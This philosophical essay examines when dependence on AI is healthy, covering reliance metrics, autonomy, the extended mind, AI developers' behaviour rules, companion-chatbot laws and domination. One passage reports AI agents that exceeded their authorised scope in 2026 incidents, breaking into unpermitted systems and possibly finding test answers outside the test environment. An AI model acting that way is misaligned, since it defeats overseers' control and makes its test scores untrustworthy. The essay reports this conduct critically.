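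A program may lack this indirect evidence, which a cardiologist has. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A cardiologist has passed examinations, and she has colleagues who may notice her mistakes. The only evidence for a program may be its seller's brochure. Hardwig's argument therefore applies to machines only where competent people have examined the machine and would speak up if it were bad. If an agricultural college has tested the weed program on hill farms, the agronomist can reasonably rely on the college's verdict. Jacovi and colleagues count this as extrinsic trust "by proxy", and point out that whether the expert deserves to be believed is then a matter of trust between people.

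### Good decisions that turn out badly

The program will sometimes be wrong, however sensibly the agronomist relies on it. Whether she relied on it too much in those cases depends on which of two standards we use. Researchers often call reliance appropriate if a person accepts a system's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is incorrect. Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance in their paper *In Search of Verifiability*. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should accept the advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would, and reject it otherwise.

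Fok and Weld have two objections to judging reliance by its outcome. The first is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient happened to be unlucky. The second is that the standard can give opposite verdicts on the same decision. Suppose a program makes identical predictions for two loan applicants with identical details, and one repays while the other defaults. By this standard, the lender was right to follow the program for one applicant and wrong to follow it for the other, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time using a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system, her choice is clearly sensible, even if this is the one case in 100,000 that the system gets wrong.

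A person can base their expectation of a system's reliability on more than its past record. Someone who looks only at the record will always defer to whichever is usually better, themselves or the system, and can never do better than that one alone. People can also consider the particular case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure because the landscape is covered in snow. They can use the advice itself too. If a system almost never gives a false positive, it makes sense to accept its positives and check its negatives. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they let the person verify the answer. A program that reports a way through a maze can draw the route, which anyone can easily check. A program that classifies a film review as positive can highlight the words that most affected its answer, but the person still has to read the review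 to check it.

Strategy-graded reliance leaves unclear whose expectation counts. If it is the person's own, an overconfident agronomist who overrules the program everywhere counts as relying on it appropriately. If it is the expectation that the evidence supports, she may fall short of the standard without being able to see why. Fok and Weld acknowledge that performance may suffer when people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the system's. The second reading is more useful. It also gives outcomes a role, since a thousand results provide considerable evidence about a strategy, though one bad result provides very little.

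### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a widely used pair of measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. The person first answers alone, then sees the system's advice, and then answers again. The researchers calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

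Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

The ratios leave out cases in which the person's initial answer and the system's advice were both right or both wrong. An older approach counts how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, but it doesn't separate relying on the advice from already agreeing with it. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covered 22 studies, of which ten used the ratios and ten used the older approach, and found no consensus on which is better.

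An example shows what the ratios capture and what they miss. Suppose the agronomist judges 1,000 photographs, 800 from lowland farms and 200 from hill farms. The program is right on 95% of the lowland photographs and 70% of the hill ones, while she is right on 80% of both. She and the program disagree on a fifth of the photographs of each kind. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right whenever they disagree.

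| | Photographs | Disagreements | Program right | Agronomist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland | 800 | 160 | 140 | 20 |
| Hill | 200 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

She and the program agree about the other 800 photographs and are right about 750 of them, whichever she follows. Her best policy is to follow the program in the lowlands and her own judgment in the hills, which gives 750 + 140 + 30 = 920 correct answers, or 92%. She scores 90% if she always follows the program and 88% if she follows it at random four times in five.

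The best policy has a RAIR of 140/150, or 93%, but an RSR of only 30/50, or 60%. The RSR is low because she was right about 20 lowland photographs but deferred to the AI. She couldn't identify those 20, and if she had trusted herself on all the lowland photographs to get them right, she would have got the other 140 wrong. Both ratios are based on outcomes, so a score below 100% doesn't show that a person did anything wrong.

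Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from what a rational person could have achieved with the information available. Let *h* be the person's own answer, *s* the system's answer and *a* the final answer. The reliance level is the probability that she goes with the system when the two differ:

*γ* = Pr(*a* = *s* | *s* ≠ *h*)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each is to be right. Someone whose level is higher over-relies, and someone whose level is lower under-relies. In the example, the rational decision-maker would follow the program in 160 of the 200 disagreements, so the appropriate level is 80%.

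Guo and colleagues then compare four scores. *R*₀ is the better of the two results from always following the system and always following oneself, here 90%. *R* is the best result that anyone could get by choosing case by case, here 92%. *B* is what the person actually scores. *R*ₘ is the best score possible for someone with her reliance level, if she followed the system in exactly the right cases. With these they split her shortfall into two parts:

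Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing by *R* − *R*₀ expresses each loss as a share of what the person and the system could gain by combining their answers. That gain is two percentage points here, so the losses are easier to read in percentage points.

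| Policy | Score | RAIR | RSR | Reliance level | Points lost through amount of reliance | Points lost through wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program in lowlands, self in hills | 92% | 93% | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the program | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Follow at random, four times in five | 88% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 4 |

The user who follows the program at random relies on it exactly as much as she should, yet she gets the worst score. The one who always follows it relies on it too much, but telling her so could lower her score. If she responded by overruling the program at random one time in five, she would drop from 90% to 88%. She needs to know that the program is weak on hill farms, which a general warning about trusting machines wouldn't mention.

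The exact split depends on how often the program and the agronomist disagree. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 23% of the lowland photographs and 38% of the hill ones. More of the disagreements would come from the hills, and the appropriate level of reliance would fall to about 71%. The three scores would stay the same, but the random follower would over-rely slightly. About 0.6 of her four lost points would come from relying too much and 3.4 from relying in the wrong cases.

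Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with a program's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the program. Participants did follow it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Nearly all of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the program was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the program alone.

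These estimates need care when every case is a different piece of text, because researchers cannot observe how often a given answer is right for a kind of case that appears only once. They can assume that the imaginary rational person knows how each case turned out, but this sets too high a standard, for the same reason that grading by outcome does. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with similar cases grouped together, and reached the same conclusions.

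It is still unclear whether people can learn which cases to doubt, but one experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they overrode wrong advice only 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

### When there is nothing to go back to

These standards fit reliance better than dependence. The best policy in the example works only because the agronomist is more accurate than the program in the hills. If she stops practising and her accuracy there falls to 65%, the program becomes the better judge everywhere, and she should always follow it. She may have judged her own skill and the program's correctly at every step, and relied on it as much as she should have. Yet she now gets 90% of the answers right, down from 92%.

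Trust that matches reliability is also little help to someone who has to follow a device she doubts, like the driver who can't read a map. If a faulty update cut the program's accuracy to 60%, an agronomist who had lost the skill might lower her trust by the right amount and still have to choose between using a bad program and leaving the field unsprayed.

A defender of the view could apply the same standard earlier, to the decision to let the skill go. That decision would then be warranted only if she has good evidence that the program will stay reliable, or that somebody else could take over if it didn't. This extension is sensible, but letting the skill go requires much stronger evidence than a decision about one photograph. A good record this year supports following the program tomorrow, but it is weaker support for assuming the program will still be reliable in ten years, after its makers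 have changed it many times or gone out of business.

### Competence and alignment

A system's accuracy may also be the wrong thing to match trust to. Suppose two weed programs each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 photographs. One mistakes crops for weeds about as often as weeds for crops. The other mistakes crops for weeds in 95 of its 100 errors, and the company that makes it sells herbicide. The agronomist could match her trust perfectly to each program's accuracy, but she would still want to know that the second program's errors could increase its maker's herbicide sales.

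In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the assistant is both competent and aligned with its user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines competence trust as trust that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do, and alignment trust as trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Lee and See had already included something like alignment under "purpose", but they mostly meant whether operators understood what a machine was for.

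Trust in the developers also matters because their interests can conflict with the user's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that developers generally want to please their users but have other goals too. They also know far more than users do about what an assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has undergone, so a user may be unable to tell whether her trust in them is justified. Manzini and colleagues therefore call for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party oversight. The user is in the position of Hardwig's patient. She can't inspect the assistant herself, so whether her trust is reasonable depends on whether competent, independent people have done so.

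Alignment can't be fully reduced to competence, because nobody can list every demand in advance. Any single demand can be treated as a matter of competence. Jacovi and colleagues allow for many contracts, and "don't favour the company that sells the herbicide" could be one of them. Writing it down also makes it easier to test. But a farmer who sends a worker to buy seed doesn't tell him not to steal it. He relies on the worker to see what he would object to, and to care. An assistant that acts for its user will also meet situations that its instructions don't cover. Alignment trust is trust that it will behave acceptably in those situations, which doesn't require it to have motives like a person's.

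In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers, acted outside their authorised scope. Some occurred during tests of the agents' abilities. The incidents show that a high test score is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its scope. Scores usually record whether an agent finished a task, and an agent can finish it by breaking into something it had no permission to access. Greater skill may add to the danger, because a more capable agent can get into more places. The incidents don't show how common such behaviour is, since nobody has published a comparable count of the times agents stayed within scope.

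They also affect the requirement that only a trustworthy system should be able to pass the test. If an agent can get outside the test environment, it may find the answers there, and its score will then overstate its competence as well. Good behaviour in a test also does not guarantee good behaviour in use, where the agent has different tools and more opportunities.

Counting breaches of scope directly in tests would help, but rare breaches are hard to rule out. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A company that gave such an agent a million similar tasks might see 3,000 breaches.

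This makes it reasonable to limit what agents can reach, but not wrong to rely on them. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust involves accepting vulnerability, so a person who is less exposed needs less trust. An agent that can sort the farm's photographs but can't start the sprayer could be good to rely on, even if nobody yet knows what it would do with the sprayer.

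## Dependence judged by its effect on personal autonomy

Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant what to do about nearly everything. It has told her which job to take, how to answer her sister's messages and whether to see a man again. The advice is good, and after two years she earns more and quarrels less. Her trust in the assistant roughly matches its record. Many people would still feel that something has gone wrong, because Ruth has stopped running her own life.

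On the autonomy view, dependence on technology is healthy when it leaves people governing their own lives and harmful when it doesn't, even if their results improve. A supporter of the cost-benefit view can count lost autonomy as one more harm, but then a large enough benefit, such as a pay rise, would make up for it.

Danaher describes two ways in which assistants might threaten autonomy. One is that they might break the link between what a person does and what happens. He imagines proudly telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming, when a robot did it on a timer. He can take credit for buying the robot but hardly for the clean floor. He finds this acceptable in some cases, and vacuuming seems to be one of them.

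Danaher takes more seriously the threat that an assistant will shape the choices themselves by deciding which options people see. The critic Evgeny Morozov compares this to invisible barbed wire, which keeps people in a space they did not choose while they believe they can go anywhere. Danaher judges the threat using the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, in which a person chooses autonomously if she can understand the reasons for her choice, has an adequate range of worthwhile options, and is free from coercion and manipulation.

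How Ruth uses the assistant therefore matters as much as how often she uses it. If it names one job and she takes it without knowing why, she may fail Raz's condition about reasons. If an equally accurate assistant instead explains the pros and cons of three jobs, she still has to decide what she wants.

### Skilled competence and authentic values

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply the idea to people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors, judges and drivers. They hold that governing oneself has two main conditions. The competence condition requires the abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control. The authenticity condition requires that a person's values and motives are really her own. Both can hold in one area of life and fail in another, so a doctor might lose autonomy over what she prescribes but keep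 it everywhere else.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI undermines competence, the ability to make informed judgements within an area of expertise, by failing without warning. If a shovel is damaged, its user can see or feel the damage. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how scans go wrong. When a patient stops holding his breath, they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. Most AI systems give their users no such signal. A program that has learned to recognise bananas partly by their colour may mistake another bright yellow object for one and still report high confidence.

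A skilled person relies on feelings of doubt to judge when to stop and look again rather than carry on without thinking. When a system fails silently, she has no reason to feel doubt, so she cannot tell whether her decisions are serving her aims. Buijsman and colleagues therefore consider this a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy.

So far the autonomy view leads to much the same advice as the view that trust should match reliability. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case looks unlike the ones the system learned from, which would have helped the agronomist as soon as she opened a photograph from a hill farm. They also discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. It counts painkillers patients have bought for their pets, and another program could point out which prescriptions came from vets. Buijsman and colleagues expect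 such warnings to help but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking.

Some of their other proposals concern the work left to people. In a trial of breast cancer screening, researchers replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist and the system read each scan separately, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged it. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist kept reading whole scans instead of checking a machine's answers. NarxCare shows how an institution can do the opposite. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled "overprescribers" and risk losing their licences. A doctor may know that the system is wrong about the dog's painkillers and still not dare to overrule it.

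### Values that change without notice

The authenticity condition further distinguishes the autonomy view. Philosophers have often asked whether a person's decision fits the values she holds when she makes it. Buijsman and colleagues also ask how she came to hold them. People's values change throughout their lives, mostly without harm, and philosophers disagree about which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that the person must at least be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't consider whether it fits the kind of person she is.

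In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people were more likely to argue for the position the model was biased towards, and to express it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. In another experiment, people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system and kept making the same kind of mistake after the researchers took the system away.

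These experiments give good evidence that a system can change what people think without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that many small shifts could add up over the years until a person's values are no longer her own. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, since the image experiment tested people on only one unaided task, and an opinion about social media is far from a person's deepest commitments. But if the prediction is right, the damage would be harder to repair than a lost skill. A person who can no longer do mental arithmetic finds out the first time she tries, but she would judge a shift in her values by her new values and may well approve of it.

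Buijsman and colleagues accept some losses of autonomy. A programmer who depends on an AI system may become worse at writing code alone, but they think this may not matter if she and the system together write better code than she ever could by herself. They acknowledge that dependence often reduces people's autonomy in one task while increasing their ability to pursue larger goals. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing the ability to code or do sums.

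The concession is sensible, and it makes the verdict depend on the role the task plays in a person's life. Some programmers write code only to get an app built, but one who wants to spend her days writing it well may lose something important even if the app improves.

### The abacus and the calculator

In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes "complementary" tools, which teach their users a skill, from "competitive" ones, which make people more capable only while they have them. People who become expert with an abacus eventually stop needing it, because they can picture the beads and move them in their heads. He thinks the slide rule and the map teach their users in the same way. His competitive tools include satellite navigation and the calculator, which leaves people no better at arithmetic without it than when they started.

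Danaher, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), finds these definitions imprecise and tightens them. He says a user who has mastered a complementary tool can do the same task about as well with a mental equivalent, while a user who loses a competitive tool is no better at the task than before she had it, and may be worse. The possible decline matters because a user who returns to her original ability has lost only the tool.

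The distinction is useful to anyone who designs or buys a tool and cares what users learn. It also helps predict dependence, since people have a fallback if using a tool teaches them to manage without it. But how people use a tool can matter more than what kind of tool it is. A pupil who estimates 19 × 21 in her head and then checks it on a calculator is getting practice. A tourist who follows a paper map street by street and never looks up may learn very little about the city.

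Whether a tool improves what its user can do without it is, however, a poor test of its effect on autonomy. Spectacles are a competitive tool, because a short-sighted person who takes them off sees no better than before, but they let her drive, work and go where she likes. A calculator can help someone who is bad at arithmetic find out that her employer has underpaid her. If the autonomy view counted these tools as harmful, it would be hard to see why anyone should want autonomy.

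Krakauer's deeper worry is about tools that make people's choices for them, such as a health tracker that determines what its owner orders from a menu. He compares recommendation software to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which was so delicious that the sailors who ate it stopped caring about getting home. The lotus changed what they wanted but presumably left their skills, such as rowing, intact.

### Moral judgement as a skill

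Someone who hands over moral decisions to machines might lose both their skill in making them and their values. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She starts from Aristotle's idea that people become just or brave by repeatedly doing just or brave things in situations that call for them. With practice, they learn to notice what matters, weigh it and act on it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compares moral deskilling with the history of work, in which machines made many craft skills redundant. If machines make the decisions through which people practise moral judgement, people may not develop it. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, and considers how technology might also help people become more morally skilled.

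Vallor had applied the argument to soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She argues that courage, honour and compassion help to separate legitimate soldiering from criminal or mercenary violence and give soldiers a reason to hold back. Soldiers acquire these virtues partly by making moral decisions about force. If autonomous weapons and cyber systems make those decisions instead, the profession may lose the virtues. Vallor thinks this remains a serious risk even when a person supervises the machine and can stop it.

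A lieutenant who sees two men digging beside a road at night may not know whether they are laying a mine or clearing a drain. If she waits and finds out in the morning that it was a drain, she has learned something about when to wait. A supervisor who watches a machine sort a hundred such cases can stop it, but knowing when to do so takes judgement that he may have had few chances to acquire.

This resembles the earlier worry about surgeons who lose their skill to robots. However, a hospital with no surgeons left could still count how many patients survived the robot's operations, while an army that had lost its moral judgement might not recognise what was wrong with its machines' decisions, since people need some moral judgement to do so.

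Practice can also make people worse. War gives soldiers many chances to become callous, as when a lieutenant fires at the men and hears no more about it. Vallor's argument therefore depends on good conditions, such as officers who set an example and time to think about what happened. It also does not show that soldiers need to practise on live decisions. If a machine made fewer mistakes about men with shovels, it would be hard to justify to their families that the army had left those decisions to soldiers to preserve its moral character. Exercises, case studies and the many decisions that armies would still leave to people might provide enough practice. Vallor's argument about how moral skill develops is philosophical, and it does not establish how much practice a soldier needs.

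### Depending on other people

Several philosophers reject the assumption that a healthy adult is self-sufficient and loses some autonomy with every tool or helper she relies on. The autonomy view, as described so far, may seem to make this assumption.

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre points out that everyone begins life helpless, most people end it needing care, and illness or injury can make people dependent in between. Moral philosophers have mostly written as if dependence happened only to other people. MacIntyre argues that people learn to think for themselves only because parents, teachers and others look after them and correct them. Adults still need correction, because friends and colleagues can often see when a person is fooling herself. On this account, a person who depended on nobody would be worse at governing her own life.

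Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws partly on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay criticises theories of justice that picture society as an agreement among independent equals, because they leave out people who can't be independent and those who care for them. A mother who looks after a dependent child has less time to earn money or defend her own interests, so she comes to depend on others too. Kittay argues that society owes support to both mother and child. It would make no sense to treat Sesha's dependence as a failure that better habits could have prevented.

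Writers on relational autonomy, such as Jennifer Nedelsky, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, keep the idea of autonomy but hold that people develop and exercise it through their relationships. A pupil may depend on a good teacher as much as a wife depends on a husband who checks every receipt, but the teacher increases the pupil's autonomy while the husband reduces his wife's. To judge a case of dependence, one has to look at how the relationship affects the dependent person's autonomy.

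These arguments refute the view that dependence is bad in itself, but they do much less to defend Ruth's way of living. MacIntyre's parents and teachers are trying to raise someone who can reason without them, and if Ruth's assistant makes all her decisions, it is not doing that. MacIntyre also stresses that people who receive care should learn to give it. Ruth's sister might once have asked for Ruth's advice in return. If Ruth takes every problem to a machine, she may spend less time with the people who could correct her, and they may lose her help with their own problems.

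### When a tool belongs to the person

Another reply is that some tools become part of the user's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, and that part of his mind is in the notebook.

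Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's:

- He uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary, because people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

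If they are right, asking whether Otto would be more autonomous without his notebook is like asking whether Inga would be more autonomous without her memory. Taking the notebook from him would be more like injuring him than confiscating a tool. He depends on it completely, and because of it he can still decide to go to a museum and get there.

Ruth's assistant has the first three features, since she consults it constantly, always has it in her pocket and accepts its answers automatically. It lacks the fourth because it composes advice she has never considered, whereas Otto's notebook contains his own entries. The fourth feature may or may not be necessary for something to be part of a mind, but it matters a great deal for autonomy. If it were not required, a belief could count as Ruth's own merely because she accepted it without question, and the best way to make an assistant part of her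 would be to stop her thinking about what it tells her. An assistant that only stored her appointments and her own notes would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

A tool could be part of someone's mind and still be unreliable. Automation researchers warn against the same automatic acceptance that helps the notebook count as part of Otto's mind. If a malicious neighbour changed the address in it, Otto would confidently walk to the wrong street.

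### Endorsement on reflection

The same kind of dependence can serve one person's life and take over another's, so one obvious way to judge it is to ask the person. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed theories of autonomy in which people can have preferences about their own preferences. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to want it. By this standard, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it after thinking it over. Ruth might be glad that a machine does her tax return but dismayed to realise that it has written every message to her sister since March.

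The criterion has several advantages. It treats the two programmers differently, which seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to be self-sufficient. It also stops other people from deciding that Ruth's pleasures are bad for her.

But Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. The lotus-eaters were willing too, and if Odysseus had asked them to reflect, they would have told him they still preferred the lotus. When a dependence has shaped people's preferences, their endorsement of it may show only how strongly it has influenced them.

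In a hypothetical survey of 100 people about to try a companion app, 30 say they would be content to spend most evenings talking to it. A year later, 80 say so. The figures would be the same whether the additional 50 had found the app better company than they expected, or had seen less of their friends, become awkward around them and come to find the app easier.

It would be too strict to ignore every preference that dependence has shaped. Learning to read can make someone want books, and nobody thinks that preference is suspect because reading caused it. A better test is whether a person would still accept a preference if she saw how she came to have it. John Christman has defended a historical condition of this kind, and Buijsman and colleagues' proposed minimum condition about awareness serves a similar purpose. Such a test would catch many cases. For example, a man who learns that his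 companion app pleads with him whenever he tries to log off might be annoyed and decide that he is less fond of it than he thought. But the test could miss other cases, since a lotus-eater who hears that the lotus made him forget his home may not mind.

Endorsement on reflection is therefore not sufficient, but it is better evidence in some cases than in others. People reflect using particular abilities, including their sense of what matters to them and their memory of how else they might live. Satellite navigation hardly affects these abilities, so when a driver says she doesn't mind being unable to read a map, there is little reason to doubt her. Ruth's assistant, however, has been telling her what to care about for two years. If she now says she is happy to let it, her answer is less reliable because it depends on an ability that the assistant may have weakened. It is less reliable still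 if she asks the assistant to help her think about it.

Ruth's answer therefore needs support from other evidence, but this does not justify forcing her to give up her dependence. She could spend a month making her own decisions and then answer again, or ask her sister what has changed. She will learn less from the month if she has already lost touch with the people she used to ask, so it is better to try it early. Her wishes before she began are also evidence, though people are entitled to change their minds.

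Endorsement also cannot be necessary in every case. Kittay's daughter may never be able to reflect on her dependence as the criterion requires, but it would be absurd to conclude that her care is unwarranted. Others have to ask whether care serves people in her position well.

### The rules that AI developers have written

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has told Claude that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. When people rely on Claude for emotional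 support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

So Anthropic does not treat a person's endorsement of their dependence as sufficient either. It also considers the person's interests, which leaves room to question the dependence of a willing addict. For reliance on AI for information, it adopts the standard of the view about trust and reliability, which requires that the source be reliable and that people's trust respond to how reliable it is.

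The criterion is hard to apply because Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse from a conversation that may be four lines long. When Ruth asks how to answer her sister, nothing in her message shows that it is her three-hundredth such request, or that she used to write her own replies. Users would find Claude insufferable if it asked all of them whether they had considered writing their own messages, and Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising. The written rule also does not guarantee the behaviour. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, conceded that Claude does not follow the constitution 100 percent of the time.

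OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, "human agency" is now one of its five main values, and models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the document. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of its examples, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may consider priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. Ruth could use such an assistant and still choose her own job.

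Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should also check with a user when it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, as the blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms that he wants to make an exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask.

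This is a sensible way to handle puddings. His earlier wish is a reason to have him pause, but he can still decide by what he wants now. Under the same rule, Odysseus would have asked the lotus-eaters whether they were sure and then given them the lotus. OpenAI has a good reason to accept that result, since a model that overruled people for their own good could do great damage. But the rule protects people against impulses, which a moment's thought can correct, much better than it protects them against a dependence that has slowly changed what they want.

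OpenAI handles emotional dependence more firmly. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company has classed emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and trained its model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment. By this standard, a user's approval is not enough to make dependence acceptable, because someone with an exclusive attachment to a chatbot may be entirely happy with it.

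### Legal criteria for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have concentrated on AI companions and mostly avoided asking what users would endorse. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or induce addiction and dependence. It also required providers to assess how dependent users had become, intervene when they showed signs of addiction, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

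The ban on design goals depends on what the company is trying to do, so a regulator could enforce it without assessing users' mental states. A provider could still cause a great deal of dependence by accident, which is presumably why the draft also included a duty to watch for signs of it in users. That second duty clearly intrudes on users' autonomy. The company has to monitor a lonely man's feelings to find out whether he depends too much on his companion, and then decide whether the way he spends his evenings is healthy.

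California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires much less. If a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human being, the operator must make clear that it is not one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law sets no limit on how much an adult may depend on a companion. It gives users information and leaves the judgement to them, which respects their autonomy as long as they can still use the information. Most people who are attached to a companion app probably already know that it is not human.

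## Dependence judged by who holds power over it

The company behind a companion app can change the companion's personality overnight, double the price or close the service, and a user who has grown attached to it can do little but complain. Some philosophers hold that his dependence is harmful even if he is entirely happy with the app and the company never does any of these things, because it puts him at the mercy of people he cannot control or leave.

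### Dependence on things and on people

The distinction behind this view comes from Rousseau's *Emile; Or, On Education* (1762), which is about a boy's upbringing. Rousseau held that people depend on things by nature and on other people through society. He thought dependence on things does no harm to freedom, while dependence on people causes every vice and corrupts both master and slave. The boy's tutor should therefore keep him dependent only on things. A boy who can't reach an apple may learn to climb, but one whose nurse withholds it learns to flatter her or scream. For adults, Rousseau's remedy was law. If nobody could bend a state's laws, as nobody can bend the laws of nature, living under them would be like depending on things.

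Other people can often still control a networked machine after its owner has come to rely on it. A farmer's hand pump can fail because of rust or drought, but nobody can shut it off remotely. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken tractors and harvesters from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine, and then found that somebody had locked them remotely. Anyone with that power can also use it against a farmer who has paid for his tractor.

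A person who depends on a networked system usually depends on people too. The more those people can still do to the system, the more the person depends on them. Someone whose program runs on their own computer, without a connection, depends less on its maker. The program would still work if the maker went bankrupt, at least until the computer broke.

### Domination and the kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if he is at the mercy of someone who can interfere arbitrarily in his choices, without having to take account of his interests and opinions. Pettit calls this domination. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while his master's good mood lasts, so he has to watch that mood and protect it. A law, by contrast, can interfere with people without dominating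 them if they control the people who make it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that freedom depends much more on how likely interference is than on whether it is possible. The objection is reasonable, since almost any neighbour could burn one's house down. But the likelihood can change quickly when a supplier gets a new owner or falls out with its customer. A supplier's power can also affect people before the supplier uses it. A newspaper that keeps the only copy of its archive on one company's servers has a reason to be gentle when it reports on that company.

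The social critic Ivan Illich thought that competition between suppliers often doesn't solve the problem. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he distinguished an ordinary monopoly, in which one brand dominates, from a "radical monopoly", in which one kind of tool removes the alternatives to itself. If a shop sells only one brand of cola, a thirsty customer can still drink water. Cars create a radical monopoly when planners who expect everyone to drive put homes, shops and offices too far apart for walking. Residents then need a car, however many makes they can choose from.

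### Four tests

Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), breaks domination into three parts. One party depends on the relationship, the other has more power, and nothing stops the stronger party from using that power arbitrarily. Lovett measures dependence by what it would cost to leave. Together with Illich's point, this suggests four tests for dependence on a technology:

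- A substitute exists, and not only another brand of the same tool.
- People can afford to switch to it, in time as well as money.
- The supplier can't withdraw or change the service at will.
- Those affected can contest decisions before someone with the power to overturn them.

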